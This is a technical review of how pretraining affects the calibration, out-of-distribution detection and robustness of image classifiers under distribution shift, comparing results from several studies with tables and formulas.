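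Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks per ensemble, but five gave most of the benefit. They also trained single networks with twice as many filters, to check whether the ensembles did better only because they were larger. Under medium and strong distortion, these wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the ordinary ones. An ensemble of five takes five times as much compute to train and run as one network, so it is a more compute-intensive alternative to pretraining than temperature scaling is. For a user who can download pretrained weights, an ensemble may well also take more compute than using those weights.

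### Eight tasks with real shifts

Ovadia and colleagues included no pretrained networks in their image comparison, and their distortions were artificial. Roschewitz and colleagues included them and used shifts that arise in practice.

| Task | Classes | What changes in the shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Living17: groups of animals | 17 | Subtypes absent from training |
| Entity30: broad categories | 30 | Subtypes absent from training |
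| iWildCam: wildlife photographs | 182 | Locations, and how common each species is |
| DomainNet: everyday objects | 345 | Paintings, sketches, clip art and other drawings replace photographs |
| CameLyon: tumours in tissue slides | 2 | Hospital and staining |
| Chest X-rays: healthy or diseased | 2 | Scanner, patients, and how common disease is |
| Retina photographs: diabetic eye disease | 5 | Country, equipment, and how common each grade is |
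| EMBED: breast density in mammograms | 4 | Scanner |

They trained six architectures from random weights: ResNets with 18 and 50 layers, EfficientNet, MobileNet, ConvNeXt and a ViT. They also fine-tuned the image encoders of DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE on every task. On the four medical tasks, they added the image encoder of BiomedCLIP, which learned from 15 million biomedical images with text. Each network was trained with each of five losses, including cross-entropy and label smoothing. That gives 240 models from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones. The total of 420 matches the number they report, so they apparently ran each combination once, without repeated runs to show how much results vary by chance.

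The strongest recalibrators tested used a few photographs of textures, such as fabric or bark, unrelated to the task. For temperature scaling, the held-out set included about one texture image for every ten task images, and each texture image had a target of $1/K$ for every class. The best temperature for the mixture is higher than for the task images alone, because confident predictions on textures raise the loss.

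Energy-based scaling (EBS) goes further and gives each image its own temperature. It first summarizes the image's logits by their energy,

$$F(z) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

which is low when the logits are large. It then fits one bell curve, $P_1$, to the energies of correctly classified held-out images and another, $P_2$, to those of misclassified images and textures. The temperature for an image is

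$$T(z) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(F(z)) + \theta_2 P_2(F(z))$$

where $T_0$ is the ordinary fitted temperature and the method learns $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ from the same images. With positive $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, an image whose energy is typical of mistakes gets a higher temperature and therefore a lower confidence.

For single networks, plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as EBS under shift. But it applies one temperature to all images, so it cannot distinguish shifted images from familiar ones and can only lower confidence on both. That improves calibration only where the network is overconfident and harms it elsewhere. This fits the finding that, on several tasks, recalibrating with textures improved calibration on shifted images but made it worse on familiar ones.

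The fine-tuned models were better calibrated under shift than the from-scratch models, even when the from-scratch models had EBS. They were also better calibrated on familiar data, so lower overall confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. After recalibration, lowering confidence overall would usually improve calibration on one kind of data and worsen it on the other.

### Accuracy, training length and model size

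The fine-tuned models had their largest advantage in the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that higher accuracy explains part of this gain, but they do not separate out that part. The ECE also improved, but higher accuracy could explain this too. If a pretrained network loses 10 points of accuracy under a shift where another network loses 20, its calibration gap can be smaller even if its confidence is no more responsive to the shift.

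It's also hard to judge how well the from-scratch models were trained, because Roschewitz and colleagues do not report the number of epochs. They chose which version of each model to keep by its validation accuracy, which does not prevent overconfidence. Recalibration should correct much of that overconfidence on familiar data, so a poor stopping point is more likely to have lowered the baseline's accuracy than to have worsened its average calibration.

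The from-scratch baseline with EBS is also an average over six architectures, some much better suited to training from scratch than others. Someone choosing a network for a particular task would pick the best of them, and the average comparison does not show how much of the gap would remain against that network.

Roschewitz and colleagues checked whether the pretrained models did better because they were larger. They compared a ViT-Base trained from scratch with one fine-tuned from DINOv2, and the pretrained one was better calibrated. Among models trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse as size increased, so size does not explain the gain.

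But a ViT trained from scratch is a weak baseline for training sets of this size (about 35,000 to 272,000 images). Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained several architectures from scratch on their own version of the Living17 task. On familiar subtypes, the ViT reached 79.8% accuracy with an ECE of 11.4 points, while an 18-layer ResNet reached 90.1% with an ECE of 4.0. The DINOv2 comparison is good evidence that pretraining improves a ViT, but it probably overstates what pretraining would add to the best network one could train from scratch.

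For some tasks, the shifted images may also be less new to the pretrained encoder than to the other networks. Living17 and Entity30 take their images from ImageNet, and an encoder trained on web images may already have learned about the held-out subtypes. This is a legitimate benefit to users, but it means the shift is not the same for the pretrained encoder as for the other networks. Such prior exposure is less likely to matter when the shift is a change of mammography scanner.

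### Ensembles of fine-tuned models

Ensembling still improved calibration when the members were pretrained. Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the probabilities of random groups of three models they had already trained. Under shift, the ensembles were better calibrated than their individual members, with or without recalibration. Ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results overall and were much better calibrated than ensembles of models trained from scratch. So the benefits of pretraining and ensembling are at least partly additive.

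These ensembles combined encoders with different pretraining, such as CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. The encoders probably make different mistakes. Three copies fine-tuned from the same weights would start with identical features and might disagree less, so averaging them might correct fewer errors.

Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while fitting one to the whole ensemble after averaging worked better on familiar data. Adding textures to the held-out set had helped single networks but often made ensembles less well calibrated, plausibly because averaging already lowers confidence and lowering it further makes the ensemble underconfident.

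### Robustness or an offset that cancels

Some pretrained networks are better calibrated on shifted data than on familiar data. *Beyond Overconfidence* reports this for ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, three newer ImageNet classifiers pretrained on the full ImageNet collection. They were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, where ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older ViT.

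The pattern reversed on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newer photographs collected in the same way as the original test images. The ECE of the three newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the ECE of three older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Calibration error in the newer networks also fell as artificial corruptions became more severe, even though accuracy dropped.

ECE can fall even when confidence does not follow accuracy. Suppose two classifiers have the same accuracy on every dataset, and each shift lowers their confidence by the same amount. Classifier A starts out underconfident and classifier B slightly overconfident.

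| Data | Accuracy of both | Confidence of A | Error of A | Confidence of B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 85% | 77% | 8 points under | 87% | 2 points over |
| Mild shift | 75% | 73% | 2 points under | 83% | 8 points over |
| Severe shift | 60% | 67% | 7 points over | 77% | 17 points over |

Under the mild shift, A's calibration error falls from 8 points to 2, while B's rises from 2 to 8. But A is no more robust to the shift than B, since both lose 10 points of accuracy and 4 of confidence. Their calibration errors move in opposite directions because A starts out underconfident and B overconfident.

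Fitting a temperature on familiar data removes this difference by raising A's confidence there by 8 points and lowering B's by 2. If the corrections stay about the same size on shifted data, both classifiers are overconfident by 6 points under the mild shift and by 15 under the severe one. In that case, the correction worsens A's calibration on shifted data even though it improves it on familiar data.

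Temperature scaling also raised EVA's ECE, by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of corruption. Recalibration harmed ConvNeXt too on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassified them. Much of the apparent robustness was therefore an offset, which is how *Beyond Overconfidence* explains the falling ECE.

Even after recalibration, the newer networks had a lower ECE than the older ones on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. Their confidence also rose less relative to their accuracy than the older networks' did, which agrees with the slower loss of calibration that Minderer and colleagues saw in ViT and MLP-Mixer. The newer networks were also more accurate, and it is unclear how much of their remaining advantage came from losing less accuracy.

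It is unclear whether pretraining caused the newer networks' different behavior under shift. One of the three older networks, the ViT, was also pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, but its ECE rose under shift like that of the other two. The newer networks differ from the ViT in architecture, form of pretraining and regularization, and *Beyond Overconfidence* does not vary these factors separately.

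After fine-tuning on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, ConvNeXt and BEiT no longer showed the unusual pattern, and their calibration error rose with their classification error under corruption. *Beyond Overconfidence* takes this as evidence that the robustness came from extensive pretraining on similar images, not from the architecture. But fine-tuning also replaced the last stage of ImageNet training, whose strong regularization may have produced the underconfidence. If so, the pattern disappeared because fine-tuning removed the underconfidence that had offset the effect of corruption.

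### New subtypes of known classes

Su and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy separately from the drop in confidence, so their experiments can show which of the two pretraining changes. They studied subtype shift, in which the test images belong to known classes but to subtypes absent from training. For instance, a classifier that learned "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars might have to recognize a ship.

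The largest test used 25 broad ImageNet categories, with 383 subtypes for training and 3,872 new ones for testing. A 50-layer ResNet, trained from scratch for 50 epochs, had 91.0% accuracy on the familiar subtypes and 60.7% on the new ones. Its mean confidence fell less, from 93.4% to 82.3%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.5 to 21.7 points.

Su and colleagues then asked whether any equally large loss of accuracy would have this effect. They applied 15 standard corruptions to images of the familiar subtypes and interpolated between severities to find the level at which each corruption lowered accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. The table gives their results, in percentage points, for the same kind of ResNet on four datasets. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 use smaller sets of ImageNet classes, and the last dataset contains photographs of plants, animals and other organisms.

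| Dataset | Accuracy lost on new subtypes | Confidence lost on new subtypes | Confidence lost to equally harmful corruption | ECE on new subtypes | The same after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ImageNet categories | 30.3 | 11.2 | 18.6 | 21.7 | 17.8 |
| Living-17 | 32.4 | 8.9 | 19.0 | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 38.6 | 16.2 | 23.1 | 26.5 | 18.7 |
| iNaturalist | 12.6 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 19.3 | 8.3 |

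Corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average, and new subtypes lowered it by about 10. A blurred image has weaker evidence for every class, but a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal can have strong evidence for the wrong class. Tests with blur and noise may therefore overstate how trustworthy a network's confidence is under less visible shifts.

A temperature fitted on familiar subtypes reduced the ECE on new ones, but most of the error remained on three of the four datasets. Su and colleagues also fitted the temperature on the new subtypes, which requires labels nobody would have in practice. This lowered the ECE on the new subtypes to between 2 and 5 points but raised it to about 10 on the familiar ones, the same conflict as in the fog example.

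The pretrained model was a ResNet already trained on ImageNet-1K, then frozen and given a new final layer trained for the 25 categories. The new subtypes come from ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-1K, so the network had not learned them as classes.

| 25 ImageNet categories | From scratch | Frozen, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on new subtypes | 30.3 points | 28.0 points |
| Confidence lost on new subtypes | 11.2 points | 14.5 points |
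| Calibration gap | 19.2 points | 12.8 points |
| Confidence lost per point of accuracy, new subtypes | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Confidence lost per point of accuracy, corruption | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Pretraining removed a third of the calibration gap. More than half of the improvement came from confidence, which fell by 3.3 points more than in the from-scratch network, and the rest came from accuracy, which fell by 2.3 points less. This is the clearest evidence that pretraining can make confidence more responsive to a shift. Temperature scaling could not have matched this result, since it narrowed the from-scratch network's gap only to 16.4 points. Su and colleagues do not report the effect of temperature scaling on the pretrained network.

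Under corruption, pretraining had the opposite effect. For each point of accuracy lost, the pretrained network's confidence fell by 0.56 points, compared with 0.76 for the network trained from scratch. The pretrained network could still be better calibrated on blurred images if it lost less accuracy than the other network.

The pretrained network differed in more than its starting weights. It was frozen, had learned 1,000 detailed classes instead of 25 broad ones, and had seen over twice as many images. Freezing and detailed labels are unlikely to explain the gain. Su and colleagues tested both separately on Living-17 and Nonliving-26 by training ResNets from scratch on the detailed labels of the familiar subtypes, freezing them, and adding a final layer for the broad classes. For the 50-layer ResNet, the calibration gap changed by less than half a point.

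The wider range of classes in ImageNet-1K is a better candidate explanation, since variety in the training data clearly matters. The from-scratch network was trained on 117 subtypes of dog and classified new ones with 96.0% accuracy and an ECE of 2.2 points, but it was trained on only three kinds of big cat, and on new ones its accuracy was 5.3% and its ECE was 80.6 points. In a controlled test, Su and colleagues raised the number of subtypes from one to four while keeping the number of training images per category fixed. The calibration gap fell from 30.6 to 22.6 points without any pretraining.

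But that improvement came from accuracy, as the drop on new subtypes shrank from 53.7 points to 40.0. Judging by the gaps, confidence fell by roughly 0.43 points for each point of accuracy lost in both cases, whereas pretraining raised that ratio from 0.37 to 0.52. Greater variety within the known categories therefore does not reproduce pretraining's effect on confidence, at least over the small range that Su and colleagues tested.

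## Detecting inputs from outside the training classes

Anomaly scores are meant to detect images that belong to no known class, such as a mushroom shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. Su and colleagues found that these scores only weakly flag the new subtypes from the previous section, which still belonged to known classes. The scores rely on the classifier's confidence or its internal features, and pretraining could improve both.

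### Lower confidence or richer features

Lowering a network's confidence helps detection only if confidence falls further on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, because AUROC depends on the order of the scores. A network that becomes less confident about everything gains almost nothing. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of some 40 detection methods, applied temperature scaling to networks trained from scratch on CIFAR, which changed the average AUROC by less than a point.

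Pretraining could also help by giving the network features that the training classes alone don't require. A network trained only on cats and dogs needs only the features that separate the two. If the shape of the snout is enough, the network may discard the bushy tail that distinguishes a fox from both, and the fox's features will then resemble a dog's. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to tell foxes from dogs, because ImageNet has classes for both. Brief fine-tuning on cats and dogs may preserve that distinction.

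The final layer can still give no weight to the tail, in which case the pretrained network will also classify the fox as a dog with high confidence. A detector may have to use the features directly to benefit from the extra information.

### The 2019 detection results

Hendrycks and colleagues detected anomalies using only the network's confidence, measured by its maximum softmax probability, and tested each network on eight kinds of anomaly. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs, first for networks trained from scratch and then for pretrained networks.

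| Anomalies | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.2 → 96.7 | 48.8 → 96.5 | 49.4 → 67.4 |
| Rademacher (two-valued) noise | 97.5 → 97.6 | 52.3 → 98.8 | 70.7 → 75.0 |
| Artificial blobs | 94.7 → 97.2 | 85.9 → 89.6 | 76.2 → 69.5 |
| Textures | 88.3 → 93.7 | 73.5 → 79.7 | 68.7 → 72.4 |
| House numbers | 91.8 → 95.7 | 74.5 → 79.6 | 86.6 → 89.1 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 87.4 → 91.0 | 74.1 → 74.6 | 76.8 → 74.6 |
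| Scenes (LSUN) | 88.7 → 93.7 | 70.5 → 70.9 | 73.2 → 71.6 |
| Objects from other classes | 87.1 → 90.7 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 72.7 → 71.7 |
| Mean | 91.5 → 94.5 | 69.4 → 83.1 | 71.8 → 73.9 |

The large gain on CIFAR-100 comes mostly from the two noise sets. Without them, the mean rises only from 75.7 to 78.3. The network trained from scratch was about as confident on random pixels as on real test images, and pretraining corrected this almost completely. Pretraining made no difference when the anomalies were CIFAR-10 images, which are the most similar to the training images. The gain on CIFAR-10 is smaller on average but more convincing, because pretraining adds 3.6 to 5.4 points on every set of natural images.

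On Tiny ImageNet, pretraining made detection worse on four of the eight sets, and the mean excluding noise fell from 75.7 to 74.8. One possible reason is that Hendrycks and colleagues had removed the 200 Tiny ImageNet classes from the pretraining data, whereas the CIFAR networks could pretrain on classes close to their targets, such as trucks and dogs. But pretraining barely helped the CIFAR-100 network detect scenes or other objects either, so the removal probably doesn't explain the whole result. Most of the difference between the two datasets comes from noise, where pretraining added about 47 points on CIFAR-100 and 11 on Tiny ImageNet.

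In December 2019, two students, Xingchen Liu and Rongyu Wang, reproduced the detection experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues and also found that pretraining worsened the detection of blobs. With Tiny ImageNet as the in-distribution data, it lowered the AUROC from 64.8% to 60.5%. Against Gaussian noise, their from-scratch network also scored 64.8%, compared with 49.4% in the original experiments, so results on artificial anomalies may not be very stable.

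### The Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest known class, taking into account how much the features normally vary. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed it in four steps:

1. Run the $N$ training images through the network and record $f(x)$, the feature vector that enters the final layer.
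2. Average the vectors in each class $c$ to get its centre, $\mu_c$.
3. Compute a single covariance matrix for all classes from the deviations around these centres:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\bigl(f(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(f(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)^\top$$

4. Measure the distance from a new image to every centre and keep the smallest:

$$s(x) = \min_c\; \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

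The inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which familiar images vary little. Suppose a pretrained cat-and-dog classifier has two features. The first describes the snout, with cats centred on −2, dogs on 2 and a variance of 1. The second describes the tail, with both classes centred on 0 and a variance of 0.25. A fox at (1.8, 3) is close to the dogs in the first feature but far from both classes in the second. It scores ½(0.2²/1 + 3²/0.25), or about 18, while dogs score 1 on average.

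If a from-scratch network has kept only the snout feature, the fox scores 0.02, lower than most dogs. Both networks may classify the fox as a dog with equal confidence, but only the pretrained one has the information needed to flag it.

This dependence on the features can make the score unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to ResNets trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, it reached an AUROC of only 58.7% on unseen classes similar to the training classes, compared with 80.3% for the maximum softmax probability.

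### Pretrained transformers and similar classes

Fort and colleagues focused on near anomalies, which are inputs from new classes similar to the training classes. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images are near anomalies and photos of house numbers are far ones. Several earlier methods had reached about 99% AUROC on the house numbers, but the best published result on CIFAR-10 was about 85%.

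They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-100. The table gives the results with CIFAR-10 as the anomalies.

| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, maximum softmax | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, 50-layer ResNet | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT, 101-layer ResNet, triple width | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
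| ViT | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| ViT with a ResNet as its first stage | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |

The best network raised the record from 85% to 96%. Fort and colleagues tried the task themselves and scored about 96%, although they do not claim this is the best a person can do. When the datasets were swapped, making CIFAR-10 the familiar data, the same network reached 98.5%.

The 11-point improvement was a large practical advance, but it does not measure the effect of pretraining, because Fort and colleagues did not train a ViT from scratch on CIFAR-100. The smaller pretrained ResNet scored below the old record. With maximum softmax, it was hardly better than the much smaller from-scratch ResNets of Zhang and colleagues, which averaged 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet anomalies with an accuracy of only 77.3%. So the architecture, or the way it was pretrained, matters as much as whether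 it was pretrained at all. MLP-Mixer does nearly as well without attention, so attention is not essential.

The comparison supports the idea that features carry extra information. The Mahalanobis score beats maximum softmax for every network in the table, by 6.4 points for the wide ResNet. In contrast, it did much worse than maximum softmax on the ResNets trained from scratch.

Pretrained networks with similar accuracy can differ in how well they detect inputs from outside the training classes. DINO, a ViT pretrained without labels, reached 89.0% accuracy after fine-tuning and a Mahalanobis AUROC of 88.8%. When Fort and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the label-pretrained ViT early, at 88.7% accuracy, its AUROC was still 93.1%. They attribute the difference to the labels used in pretraining.

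### New bacteria

The genomics test is closer to the problem of detecting truly new classes. In real sequencing data, perhaps 60 to 80% of sequences come from bacteria that nobody has studied. Fort and colleagues used a benchmark in which a classifier learns ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and must then flag sequences from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Each input is a string of 250 DNA letters.

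A transformer was pretrained to predict hidden letters, with 15% hidden, then fine-tuned on the ten known classes. Its AUROC for detecting inputs from outside those classes was 77.5% using Mahalanobis distance, compared with 64.8% for a convolutional network trained from scratch. Using maximum softmax, the figures were 73.5% and 65.8%. Accuracy on the known classes also rose, from 85.9% to 89.8%.

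The models in this comparison differ in architecture as well as starting weights. The pretraining data also included unlabelled validation sequences, some of them from 60 other classes discovered between 2011 and 2016. The transformer was therefore pretrained on bacteria outside the ten known classes, though not on the ones in the test. A sequencing laboratory could collect such unlabelled data too, but a classifier trained from scratch would need an extra method to use it.

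### Learning from a few known outliers

Outlier exposure gives a classifier examples of anomalies during training. Fort and colleagues tested a version that needs very few. They recorded the features of a pretrained ViT and trained a linear classifier on the $K$ familiar classes together with $O$ outlier classes, repeating the outlier images until each outlier class had about as many training examples as a familiar class. The confidence that an image is familiar is then the total probability of the familiar classes:

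$$p(\text{familiar}\mid x) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} p(y=c\mid x)$$

One outlier image from each CIFAR-10 class raised the AUROC from 96.2% to 98.7%, and ten per class raised it to 99.5%. When the ViT was not first fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, one image per class gave only 88.7%. Outlier examples also raised the AUROC for the bacteria from 76.7% to as much as 88.5%.

However, these outliers came from the same classes as the test anomalies, so the classifier was learning to recognize ten known outlier classes, which is easier than detecting an unforeseen one. Zhang and colleagues forbid this overlap in their benchmark because it turns detection into ordinary classification. The result is useful when the expected anomalies are known, and it shows how easily a linear classifier can separate them in pretrained features.

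CLIP can use the names of outlier classes to detect outliers, without example images. Given only the CIFAR-100 class names, it detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 69.5%, worse than the small ResNets trained from scratch. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised the AUROC to 94.7%. So CLIP contained relevant information that its confidence among the CIFAR-100 classes did not reflect.

### Better detectors trained from scratch

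Zhang and colleagues provide stronger baselines for CIFAR. They trained 18-layer ResNets from random weights for 100 epochs, three times per method. The table gives the average AUROC on near anomalies, which are Tiny ImageNet and whichever of the two CIFAR datasets the network was not trained on.

| Method, from scratch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, maximum softmax | 88.0% | 80.3% |
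| Ordinary training, Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 58.7% |
| Ordinary training, relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 80.2% |
| Rotation prediction | 92.7% | 76.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 88.3% |

Relative Mahalanobis subtracts an image's distance from the whole training set from its distance to a particular class, so the score reflects only what is unusual for that class. Rotation prediction trains the network to recognize how far an image has been turned, which requires no labels or outside images.

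On CIFAR-10, rotation prediction improved detection by 4.7 points over ordinary training. Pretraining had gained 3.6 points in 2019 with CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, so a better training method achieves about as much as pretraining did. LogitNorm, which stops the logits from growing during training, did nearly as well as rotation prediction, with 92.3%. But rotation prediction made detection worse on CIFAR-100, and neither method came close to the pretrained ViT's 98.4% on CIFAR-10.

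Outlier exposure had the largest gains. It trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given images from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appear in the test sets. This is another use for the images that Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained on. However, half of the near test is Tiny ImageNet, which comes from the same collection as the outliers. The network may have partly learned to recognize ImageNet pictures, so the average could overstate how well it detects new classes in general.

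On ImageNet-1K, which has a much larger training set, progress has been mainly on far anomalies. A 50-layer ResNet using maximum softmax had an AUROC of 76.0% on near anomalies and 85.2% on far ones. ASH, a method that removes most of the activations in a late layer before classifying, raised the far result to 95.7% but the near result only to 78.2%. Better training from scratch helped here too, without outside data. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training image, raised ASH's near result to 82.2%.

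### Test sets that contain familiar objects

Part of the apparent difficulty on ImageNet comes from faulty test sets. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 images from each of the usual anomaly sets and found that many contained objects from ImageNet-1K classes. In the version of Places used for anomaly detection, 59.5% of the clear cases contained such objects. Its "hayfield" images, for instance, show hay, which is an ImageNet class.

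In SSB-hard, one of the two sets that Zhang and colleagues use as near anomalies for ImageNet, 41.6% of the images showed objects from the training classes. A perfect detector that treated those images like any other familiar ones would have an AUROC of only about 79%. Low scores on SSB-hard are therefore not good evidence that detectors fail on new classes.

These errors can also hide the benefits of pretraining, because they lower the scores of better classifiers. In one image, a ViT recognized oranges behind a flying fox, a kind of bat, and was justifiably confident, but this was scored as a failure. A ResNet mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low, so this was scored as a success.

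Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test, NINCO, by examining every image themselves. It has 5,879 images from 64 classes and no visible ImageNet-1K objects. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also lists ImageNet-OOD, a larger manually curated set with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested several architectures on NINCO, both with ImageNet-21K pretraining and with training on ImageNet-1K alone, which allows a fairly direct comparison. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of images from the training classes and measured the percentage of images from outside those classes that it wrongly accepted, so lower is better. The table gives the from-scratch result first and the pretrained result second. The last column uses whichever of eleven detection methods worked best for each network.

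| Architecture | Accuracy | Anomalies accepted, maximum softmax | Anomalies accepted, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 81.1 → 86.0 | 69.5 → 51.9 | 57.1 → 27.5 |
| BiT | 78.0 → 82.3 | 78.8 → 67.8 | 64.1 → 40.7 |
| Swin V2 | 84.6 → 86.3 | 69.9 → 51.1 | 60.0 → 37.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.4 → 86.3 | 64.7 → 47.2 | 58.6 → 40.5 |
| DeiT3-B | 85.1 → 86.7 | 67.3 → 61.8 | 56.9 → 47.7 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 85.1 → 85.6 | 65.3 → 50.7 | 54.4 → 45.4 |

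Pretraining helped in all six pairs, by both measures. The EfficientNetV2 pair is the most informative about confidence, because pretraining raised its accuracy by only half a point but cut the share of accepted anomalies by almost 15 points. These results are much better evidence than the 2019 averages, since the anomalies are natural images and the from-scratch networks are strong. The networks came from a public library, so their training recipes may differ in ways besides pretraining, but that is unlikely to explain a gain in every pair.

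Better features explain much of the gain for ViT and BiT. In those pairs, the benefit of pretraining was about 12 points larger with the best method than with maximum softmax, and the best methods all used the features. For ConvNeXt the benefit was about the same with either method, and for EfficientNetV2 it was smaller with the best method. The kind of pretraining also matters. A ViT pretrained as CLIP and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K reached 86.2% accuracy but accepted 53.7% of anomalies with its best method, only slightly fewer than the ViT trained from scratch.

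Feature-based scores can also miss very simple anomalies. With the Mahalanobis score, ConvNeXt accepted every plain black, white or grey image, with or without pretraining, while the pretrained ViT rejected them all. A camera fault could easily produce such images, so good average performance on natural photographs is not enough for a system that has to detect these faults.

### Classes seen in pretraining

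ImageNet-21K contains many of the classes that these tests treat as unfamiliar. Networks pretrained on it may therefore detect those classes because they have already learned them, rather than because they can detect new ones. Hendrycks and co-authors raised this objection in 2022 about tests that use CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies. It applies equally to the 96% result of Fort and colleagues, who also pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

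Bitterwolf and colleagues compared results on NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and classes that do not. Pretrained networks had a similar advantage on both groups, which is evidence against prior exposure as the main explanation for their advantage on NINCO. The comparison is not very precise, though, because some networks without pretraining did better on one group than on the other.

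One can also reply that a deployed system has the same knowledge. If its pretraining data included foxes, it will be better at flagging them, which is a real benefit to its users. This holds when the anomalies are ordinary things outside a narrow task, such as a cat photographed by a crop-monitoring camera. It doesn't hold for a defect or an organism that nobody had recorded when the pretraining data were collected. The bacteria test is more relevant to those cases, and its best AUROC without outlier examples was 77.5%.

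Seeing a class in pretraining also does not guarantee that the network will flag it after fine-tuning. ImageNet-21K has a class for fur seals, and a ViT classifier for ImageNet-21K correctly identified 92% of the Galápagos fur seals in NINCO. But when Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, the score did not flag 98% of them. The network often confused them with sea lions, an ImageNet-1K class. Either fine-tuning had erased most of the distinction between the two animals or the score failed to detect it.

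## Accuracy under image corruption and natural shift

With calibrated confidence and good anomaly scores, a user can tell when to distrust a classifier. A classifier that also stays accurate in fog, on sketches or on photographs from a new camera is better still. Pretrained networks often do better on such images, but they are often more accurate on ordinary images too, so any claim that pretraining improves robustness has to separate that effect from a general gain in accuracy.

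### Effective robustness

Suppose that a shift lowers one classifier's accuracy from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, although it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this example to show that shifted accuracy mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. Their measure, effective robustness, is the accuracy a classifier $f$ has on shifted data beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

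$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{unshifted}}(f)\bigr)$$

To find the prediction $\beta$, researchers train many networks without any special measures, test each on both kinds of data and fit a straight line. Accuracies stop at 0% and 100%, so they rarely follow a straight line as they stand. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, therefore convert them with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. (Taori and colleagues used the logit, which has a similar shape.) The line is then

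$$\Phi^{-1}(\beta(x)) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(x) + b$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, the line predicts 63% accuracy on shifted images for a from-scratch network with 80% ordinary accuracy, because the probit falls from 0.84 to 0.34. For a network with 90% ordinary accuracy, it predicts 78%. If a pretrained network reaches 90% on ordinary images and 82% on shifted ones, it beats the 80% network by 19 points on the shifted images. The line predicts 15 of those points from its higher ordinary accuracy, and the remaining 4 are its effective robustness.

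A network can have high effective robustness without being useful. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on video, counting a clip as correct only if the network classified every neighbouring frame correctly. The networks' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one of the two video sets. But adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on the same test by 8.5 points on average, because it reduced their ordinary accuracy so much. Taori and colleagues call the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces its relative robustness. A worthwhile method should raise both effective and relative robustness.

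### Longer training moves a network along the line

Comparing results against a line shows when the objection of He and colleagues, that longer training can replace pretraining, applies to robustness. Miller and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them after every epoch on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of images collected in the same way. The results for all epochs lay on one line, with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Results for networks with other sizes, optimizers and amounts of regularization lay on the same line, as did those for networks trained on as little as 1% of the images.

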